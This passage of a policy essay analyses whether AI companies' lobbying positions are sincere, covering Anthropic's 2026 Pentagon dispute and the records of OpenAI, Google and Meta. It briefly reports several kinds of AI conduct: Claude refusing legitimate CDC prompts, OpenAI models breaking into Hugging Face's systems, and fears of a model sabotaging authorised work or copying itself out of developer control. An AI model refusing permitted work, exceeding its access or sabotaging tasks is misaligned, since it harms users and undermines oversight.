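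The text and survey measures barely agree, so this may be a less direct observation of public positioning than it looks. The correlation between them was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. A text's safety score was therefore almost no help in predicting how worried its author claimed to be.

One reason is that the model judged whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the participant was. A trade association with paid staff may write a submission that covers every subject, and so score highly even if its members are not very worried. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina rewrote the model's instructions to bring the two questions closer, but the match hardly improved.

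The researchers warn against treating the gap as a measure of strategic intent. The survey is also a doubtful stand-in for private opinion, since participants gave those answers to the Commission too and they came from public data. A comparison with private meetings or internal emails would be a much better test, but outsiders rarely see those.

### When people believe what pays

An executive may sincerely come to believe whatever is good for the company, which psychologists and economists call motivated reasoning. The strategic and sincere explanations both treat belief and interest as separate, so neither accounts for this.

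Whether people come to believe the positions they argue for is hard to study outside a laboratory, because they usually choose their side. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then answered questions before the debate began.

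The debaters had already begun to persuade themselves. They were more likely to believe a factual claim if it helped their side, and they expected their side to do better in the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 removed the effect. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side also got higher scores from the judges, which suggests that lobbyists are more effective if they believe what they say.

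The effects were moderate, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. The debaters' assigned side made little difference to how they divided money between charities. An executive who has argued the same case for years, with a fortune depending on it, might persuade himself more thoroughly than a student does in 15 minutes. But executives aren't randomly assigned to companies, and he may have joined his because of what he already believed.

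*The Fake News Effect* (2020), a paper on how people judge news sources, models a motivated reasoner as someone who updates his beliefs as if he had received the real evidence plus an extra piece in favour of what he would like to be true. Suppose the real evidence about a rule is evenly balanced, but an executive hopes the rule is good, and his hope counts as evidence twice as likely to appear if the rule is good as if it is bad. A neutral person would put the chance that the rule is good at 50%, while the executive would put it at 67% and report that figure in good faith.

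In an experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), giving people a financial stake in one answer raised their reported belief in it by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was larger among people who tended to settle on whichever explanation fitted best than among those who weighed the alternatives using Bayes' rule.

Motivated belief undermines several of the eight tests. Private statements, internal documents and securities filings can expose someone who is lying, but a person who has persuaded himself will say the same thing everywhere. He would pass as sincere even though he might never have held the view if he didn't gain from it. Better tests are whether a belief survives a change of interests and whether it came before the interest. Clark and Amodei worried about AI before Anthropic had revenue, but their views on which laws would reduce the danger are more recent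 and could have followed the company's interests without either man noticing.

The same applies to people who oppose regulation. A venture capitalist who spends years telling founders and legislators that rules destroy startups may come to believe it.

### Does the motive matter?

Since motives are so hard to establish, one might instead judge a rule by its effects. A $500 million revenue threshold exempts a small startup whatever the motives of the company that lobbied for it. The text of a bill is also public once a legislator introduces it, so anyone can examine it without guessing what a chief executive thinks.

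Medicare supports this view. Byrnes did not want his plan to become law, but it became Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits. Mills did not need to know whether Byrnes was sincere. He added the plan to the Medicare bill, and the Republicans then found it hard to argue against their own idea. Similarly, if an AI firm publicly calls for strict audits, legislators could write them into a bill and see whether the firm still supports them.

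The best reply is that nobody knows all the effects of a law when it passes. Officials must still define its terms, set deadlines and decide when to punish violations, and they depend on the industry for much of what they know. Coleman calls this the regulator's dilemma. A regulator may have to require the safest practical method, but the companies know best what is practical and have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

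In 1970 Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, called the Clean Air Act "a threat to the entire American economy". Congress passed it anyway, but the car industry later persuaded the EPA to delay some of the standards. A firm that supports AI audits only for its image could also try to weaken the law after it passes, by pressing for narrow definitions and undemanding auditors while praising the law in public. A firm that wanted the audits for safety reasons would be more likely to help make them work.

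This is a good reason to care about motive, but mainly when a law leaves a lot to be decided later. Even then, a firm's interests may predict its behaviour better than its leaders' sincerity does, and interests are easier to observe. Leaders can be replaced, and honest ones may still persuade themselves that their own model is safe enough. A careful legislator would write a law that works even if the firm is insincere, with precise definitions, outside access to the models and penalties large enough to matter.

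Anyone who accuses a firm of regulatory capture still has to address motive, because Carpenter and Moss's standard requires intent. Motive also matters when a regulator has to rely on something it cannot check, such as a developer's account of its unpublished safety tests or a promise to stop training a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

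## What does Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show?

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that the company will risk a large loss to keep at least some of its stated principles. In February 2026 it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, although the defense secretary had threatened to blacklist the company. The dispute is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic supports particular AI laws, because the limits it insisted on applied only to its own product and could not hurt a competitor.

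### From a contract to an ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025.

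That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traded emails and draft contract language.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, given the consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still be wrong. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

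Both sides were arguing in public by then. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed those limits with the New York Times in February. Anonymous sources described the negotiations to reporters, and Michael and Amodei complained about the coverage in their emails.

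On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

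At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

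The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation means

The 2010 law that Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for example by hiding a malicious function in its software. Congress was worried about equipment made by global suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

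Designation lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems, including as a subcontractor. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and notify Congress. Lin found that the law does not let the secretary bar a company from civilian agencies or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. Hegseth nevertheless forbade contractors to do such business with Anthropic in a post on X.

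Semafor reported that the government usually reserves the label for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei. Anthropic called its use against an American company unprecedented, or at least never done publicly before. The label also seemed inconsistent with Hegseth's threat three days earlier to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was too important for the military to lose rather than too dangerous for it to use.

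### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the wording it published tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety filters and its security-cleared staff would stay involved.

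The contracts would therefore differ most if the law permitted a use that Anthropic considered wrong, or if the Pentagon changed its policy. Anthropic's clause would still have prohibited the use, while a limit based on Pentagon policy can disappear when officials rewrite that policy.

In a memo to employees that leaked a few days later, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his judgement of its contract deserves somewhat less weight. According to Lin, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its own contractual limits. OpenAI's filters might stop a prohibited use that Anthropic would never have known about.

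Anthropic feared that the Pentagon might use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either and called such surveillance illegal, according to WFMD. If so, Anthropic's terms would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, and Anthropic could have dropped them with little compromise of its principles. The disagreement was about who decides which uses are allowed. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to set limits beyond the law, while Anthropic did not want to rely on the law or on the department's interpretation of it.

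### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. The case in California concerned the 2010 law, Trump's order and the ban on contractors. The case in Washington, D.C., concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such designations go directly to an appeals court.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, he complained that Anthropic was using the talks for its "own public relations" and had become hostile in the press. He also warned that the company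 might disable Claude during a military operation.

The evidence contradicted that warning. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers eventually argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that the same was true of any AI developer, and that the government trusted Anthropic less because of the company's public statements.

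The appeals court in Washington gave the government much more deference. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the Pentagon's conduct a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026), dissented.

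Katsas's concern has some basis. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, and in 2025 its commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company fixed the problem. A military might reasonably decide not to depend on such a supplier. But as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), that is a reason to buy from someone else. The government could have done so without calling the company a security threat.

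Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The government's wider relations with Anthropic are less clear. In April, Amodei discussed cooperation on Anthropic's Mythos model with White House officials, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on Anthropic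 in June, yet in September the company signed the White House Accord. The government's interest in using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for cybersecurity suggests that it did not consider the company a saboteur.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

The original agreement was a small part of what Anthropic risked losing. Its full value of $200 million equals about 1.2% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that the company later reported in its prospectus. The ban on contractors threatened far more revenue because many large American companies sell to the military. In court, Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would cut its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

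Anthropic needed to show the court serious harm, so these estimates may be high. The losses Lin documented before she suspended the measures were smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and some investors were also worried. The State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies removed or blocked Claude. Anthropic had been offering it to the government for a dollar, so the immediate loss of income was probably small.

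Anthropic described the damage differently to its customers than it did in court. On 5 March, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) assured customers that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. Both accounts can be true, because Amodei was interpreting the narrow wording of the formal letter, while the estimate in court also covered Hegseth's wider ban. Still, the company stressed that the harm was limited when addressing customers who might leave, and that it was enormous when asking a judge for help. Coleman found the same practice among oil companies.

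By October, Anthropic was also warning investors in its prospectus that it might suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The gains are harder to measure. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after the ban, which suggests that the dispute attracted curious consumers. But Anthropic earns most of its money from metered use, much of it by businesses, and it earns nothing from a download unless the user later pays.

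Government lawyers cited news reports of Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as proof that the designation had not hurt it. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. The growth is equally poor evidence that the dispute helped, since demand for AI was rising quickly and Anthropic was releasing stronger models. Investment doesn't show that the dispute helped either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. The dispute evidently did not scare investors off, but they may have invested because of the technology and despite the dispute.

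Anthropic also gained respectable defenders. Supporting briefs came from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. That brief was good advertising for Anthropic, which recruits from both companies, although signing it doesn't mean an employee would change jobs. The briefs show support among organised groups and professionals, but the wider public may have seen the dispute differently.

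| Cost or gain | Size | Could Anthropic have foreseen it on 26 February? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Yes |
| Loss of other federal agencies | Little immediate revenue | Yes, Hegseth had threatened it |
| Loss of defence contractors as customers | 50–100% of that revenue, by Anthropic's estimate | Yes, Hegseth had threatened it |
| Criminal or civil penalties | Unknown | Only in part |
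| Protection by a court | Suspended most of the measures within a month | It could hope for this |
| New app users | Top of Apple's American chart | Some publicity was likely, but not this much |
| Revenue growth and investment | Large, but mostly due to other causes | Not as a result of the dispute |

Anthropic therefore knew the main penalties before it refused, but not how quickly a judge would step in. Suppose, using invented figures, that its executives expected to lose $3 billion if the government carried out its threat, and saw a 50% chance that it would and a 60% chance that a court would then prevent the damage. Their expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.4 × $3 billion, or $600 million, plus the value of the Pentagon agreement. A purely commercial company would have refused only if it expected to gain more than that from publicity, recruitment and loyalty, or to lose at least as much by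 giving in.

### Did the dispute change any rules?

So far the rules have mostly moved against Anthropic. Hegseth's memo of 9 January made "any lawful use" the Pentagon's standard term for AI contracts before its relationship with Anthropic broke down. The Pentagon kept the term after Anthropic refused it, and could insist on it more easily because OpenAI signed so quickly.

The September ruling could affect many other companies. Anthropic's petition for rehearing argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As the losing side, Anthropic has an incentive to make the ruling sound drastic, but 17 former officials from both political parties also warned in a brief that it would threaten all defence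 contractors, as Vincent reported in October.

Lin's decision, by contrast, treats a supplier's public argument about how the government should use AI as protected speech, even during contract negotiations. But a district court's ruling does not bind other courts, so a future contractor could cite it and still lose.

Anthropic did not obviously set out to win either precedent. In the emails it asked for contract terms, and it went to court only after the government had punished it. If it wins the rehearing, every government contractor will benefit, including its competitors. Four technology trade associations seem to have agreed. One of them, TechNet (2026), supported Anthropic in court although it opposed the Illinois audit law that Anthropic backed. The lawsuit is nearly the opposite of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic was paying most of the legal bill for a rule that would also protect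 its rivals.

### Strategy, conviction or government escalation?

A sceptic can make a good case that the refusal was commercial. Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful AI company, and dropping a published principle under pressure might have damaged that reputation more than losing one contract. By February, Amodei's essay and interview had made a retreat embarrassing. The company was also paying to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards, and resisting an unpopular Pentagon demand could win their goodwill. On this account, Anthropic was protecting its brand and misjudged how severely the government would retaliate.

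This account doesn't explain why Anthropic passed up an easier way to protect its brand. It could have accepted the Pentagon's clause in return for reassuring language about existing law, as OpenAI did, and told the public that its principles were intact. Few customers would have studied the difference. Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon change suppliers are also evidence against a plan for a public fight, because a quiet departure would have produced little publicity.

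Conviction explains more of the record. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, so Anthropic did not invent them for the dispute. Amodei gave the same reasons in private emails that he later gave in public. His leaked memo is also consistent with conviction. In it, he told staff that the government disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, for not supporting Trump and for keeping to its limits. The memo is weaker evidence than the emails because a chief executive writing to a large workforce is also trying to keep it loyal.

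Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders offered at a December meeting to consider exceptions to one of their limits if the Pentagon phoned for permission when the need arose. If so, the limit looks less like a principle and more like a right of approval, which is what Hegseth objected to. An officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company's permission. A sincere company might still have made the offer as a clumsy compromise, to avoid blocking the rare case where the use was clearly justified.

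Neither explanation accounts for the size of the dispute, which depended mostly on the government. When a negotiation fails, the customer ordinarily buys from someone else. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, likewise argued that the department could have ended the relationship through normal procurement channels. On the right, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. Michael's email about being "very close" supports her conclusion, since he would not have been finishing a contract with a supplier he seriously believed might sabotage the armed forces.

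The government's defenders would answer that Anthropic escalated too, by taking a private negotiation to the press. Hegseth had also gone public, issuing a public memo and being quoted in the press about the talks. But if Lin is right that officials were punishing the company for speaking out, Amodei's statement of 26 February made the punishment worse, and refusing quietly might have led to a much lighter punishment. Either he valued the publicity or he thought the public ought to know, and the record does not show which.

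The government's overreaction weakens the dispute as a costly signal, because Anthropic did not choose to lose billions. It refused a demand and then asked the courts to prevent most of the loss. But Hegseth had told Amodei what the penalty would be two days before Amodei refused, so the company at least accepted the risk. Apple never faced anything comparable when it refused to help the FBI.

Critics who doubt Anthropic's sincerity most often point out that it had sought military work. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It loosened its terms to allow offensive cyber operations, and the armed forces used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, as Semafor reported. When the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned one such use, Amodei assured officials that the company had no objection. People who think AI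 companies should stay out of war will find Anthropic's scruples selective.

But Anthropic never claimed to oppose military work. It said it wanted democracies to have the best AI, with some limits on its use, so taking defence contracts was consistent with its public position. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had refused work that paid badly and kept work that paid well, but nothing in the case suggests that it did.

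A harder test may come if Anthropic decides that its models are ready to control autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, but he objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude was not reliable enough to control them, and Claude is improving quickly. Anthropic could therefore one day accept the Pentagon's terms on weapons without contradicting anything he wrote. The change would look like the same belief applied to new facts if Anthropic had published the required standard of reliability in advance and outsiders could check that Claude met it. But if Anthropic announced the change just as it needed a favour from the government, the sceptics would have a much better case than they have now.

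## Did OpenAI, Google and Meta change position when their interests changed?

OpenAI changed its position. It asked Congress for compulsory licensing in 2023, asked the White House for a voluntary scheme in 2025, and called for compulsory rules again in 2026. Its requests were weakest when the federal government was least interested in regulating AI, which suggests strategy. Its return to compulsory rules is harder to interpret, because its models had become much more dangerous by then. Google's requests have changed little. Meta has changed what it does with its own models more than what it asks of governments.

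### OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

When a senator asked Altman in May 2023 which rules he would choose, he proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests that a model must pass before release (for example, whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control), and audits by independent experts, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. IBM's witness at the same hearing did not want a new agency, so Altman was not just repeating a position the whole industry shared. GeekWire reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

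OpenAI had taken a different position in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed a seven-page paper that the company sent to European officials in September 2022. Officials were then deciding whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brings strict transparency and human oversight requirements. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

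OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment covering AI systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to exempt tasks such as drafting job descriptions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

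The paper is weaker evidence of double-dealing than it first appears, because OpenAI sent it eight months before Altman's testimony and it concerned a much less capable model than the ones he wanted to license. But within a few weeks, Altman both asked for strict rules on future models and complained about rules for the ones OpenAI was selling. In the same month as the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

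California's SB 1047 was the first serious American bill to test Altman's support for regulation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, opposed it in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

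Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. They said that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill had been proposed. They also argued that California could not wait for Congress, which could override the state's law if it later passed its own. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company, so they were not neutral, but they knew its work well and had no job there to protect.

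OpenAI asked for much less regulation after Donald Trump returned to office. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, proposed that developers work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Companies that took part would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier.

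The tone changed along with the policy. In August 2024, Kwon praised President Biden's executive order on AI as a "landmark". Trump revoked and replaced the order, and Lehane opened the 2025 submission by quoting the new one. In May 2025, Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI then tried to limit what California would require. In an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had promised to sign the code and had already committed to a federal agreement, so it would have had little more to do. The letter did not name SB 53, which legislators were considering at the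 time. It also asked California to exempt small developers, which makes it look like an attempt to avoid a burden rather than to impose one on rivals.

### Subpoenas and the president's donations

OpenAI also put legal pressure on some of its critics in 2025. Elon Musk was suing to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business, and OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several non-profit groups. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill.

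Kwon answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents. That is a fair reason to ask about money from Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, a Californian safety bill, or why it subpoenaed groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. The subpoenas suggest that OpenAI treated some supporters of regulation as adversaries, but they do not show that it expected to defeat the bill this way. OpenAI's own staff disagreed about the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, said publicly that they did not seem great.

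OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores, although OpenAI says it supported Bores's RAISE Act. Brockman may simply disagree with his company's policy staff, or OpenAI may benefit from looking cooperative while its president pays to discourage legislators. The public record doesn't show which is true, and the donations are his own, so they are better evidence of his position than of OpenAI's.

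Perrigo reported that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had also lobbied to loosen the AI Act. The two companies wanted similar changes but lobbied separately, so Microsoft's lobbying should be treated with caution as evidence of OpenAI's position.

### The return to compulsory rules

In April 2026 OpenAI was still asking for legal protection, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that there should be "clear responsibility by the companies". OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that the bill covered disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would escape liability if it had published its safety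 reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so victims of ordinary carelessness could have gone without compensation. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

By July OpenAI was calling its approach to the states "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Under this approach, states pass closely matching laws until these amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. Lehane supported safety plans, incident reports and audits, but warned states against "mission creep" and highly technical reviews. That warning fits OpenAI's opposition to the outside evaluations proposed in Massachusetts the same month.

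OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, and in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to notify any organisation whose security their models broke through during development or testing. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said OpenAI might want to prevent harm, but also raised the possibility of a regulatory moat. The notification rule would be a poor moat, because it would mostly burden companies whose models break into other people's systems, as OpenAI's had just done.

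On 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He endorsed four California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which overstates how supportive it was in 2025.

OpenAI endorsed the four bills after California's legislature had passed them. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reported that Newsom signed two of them the same day as the endorsements. OpenAI had become involved earlier in another California measure, a chatbot law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described the company's role in negotiating that law as a new approach to the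 states.

The federal request is better evidence of a real change, because the outcome was still undecided. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a national framework in private as well as in public.

### Do OpenAI's explanations fit the dates?

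OpenAI has given three main reasons for its positions: strict rules are meant for future systems, one federal rule is better than fifty state rules, and the United States must stay ahead of China. Each reason fits the timing of some of those positions.

| Date | What OpenAI wanted | Rules are for future systems | One federal rule | Competition with China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | GPT-3 outside Europe's high-risk category | Fits | Not relevant | Not relevant |
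| May 2023 | Federal licences for the most capable models | Fits | Fits | Does not explain it |
| August 2024 | No SB 1047 | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| March 2025 | A voluntary federal scheme and relief from state laws | Does not fit | Partly fits | Fits |
| April 2026 | Limits on liability in Illinois | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not explain it |
| September 2026 | Compulsory national rules, with state laws until then | Fits | Fits | Does not explain it |

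OpenAI was already making the argument about future systems when it called for licensing in 2023. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono at that year's hearing that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and not for "what these models are capable of today." Six days later OpenAI called for an international authority over systems above a capability threshold, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. These statements resolve most of the apparent conflict with the European paper.

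If licensing was for the approach to AGI, OpenAI's 2025 submission is harder to defend. Lehane wrote then that American AI "approaches" AGI, so OpenAI should have wanted binding rules more in 2025 than in 2023, but it asked for a voluntary scheme.

OpenAI has been more consistent in preferring federal rules. Altman wanted a federal agency, Kwon wanted federal regulation, and Lehane still does. A single rule would also be cheaper for OpenAI to follow, so we can infer little about its motive from this consistency. More importantly, a preference for federal over state rules cannot explain a preference for voluntary over compulsory ones. In the SB 1047 letter, Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. By his descriptions, they would have backed a government safety institute, widened access to research resources and improved AI education. None of those aims required a frontier developer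 to make its models safer.

China was a rival in 2023 too. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised Chinese research at the hearing, Altman answered that there should be controls with "global effect". In the 2025 submission, Lehane used the same rivalry as a reason to free American companies from state laws. He had some new evidence, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a strong model that January. But Chinese models were still close behind in September 2026, and by then Lehane was arguing that strong safeguards would help the United States lead because people had to trust AI before they would adopt it. OpenAI has used competition with China to support both lighter and stricter rules, so the competition cannot explain why it chose one over the other.

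Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that the case for loosening rules to win the AI race is also weak on its merits. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up oversight may gain a lead of only a few months. In OpenAI's defence, a few months could matter a great deal if AI soon speeds up its own development. However, Altman had said that licensing would be necessary in that situation.

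### Google's steadier record

Google never asked for licensing. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, while OpenAI and Microsoft were calling for a new agency. It had already argued in Europe that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than on those that build general-purpose models, a position that suited Google because it builds such models.

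Google later opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked the White House to override what it called "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", as TechTarget reported. Just Security identified federal preemption as a common theme of the submissions to the White House. In 2026 Google opposed the Massachusetts bill. It did sign the European code of practice, though it complained about the code, and it also signed the voluntary White House Accord.

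Google's consistency is not evidence of sincerity, because its interests have stayed the same. It has been a large, established company throughout, with a profitable advertising business and good reason to prefer light and uniform rules.

Google did change one promise about its own conduct. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, it said it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together. By then military contracts had become more attractive and its employees had less power to object. But the war in Ukraine had also led many people with no stake in Google to change their minds about military technology, so either a similar change of mind or the new incentives could explain the reversal.

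### Meta and open weights

Meta's position in 2024 suited its business well. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that July that open models would make AI safer and spread its benefits more widely. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models. Giving them away therefore cost Meta little revenue and lowered the price that OpenAI and Google could charge. SB 1047 threatened open-weight developers, so Meta had a practical reason to oppose it, whatever its leaders believed.

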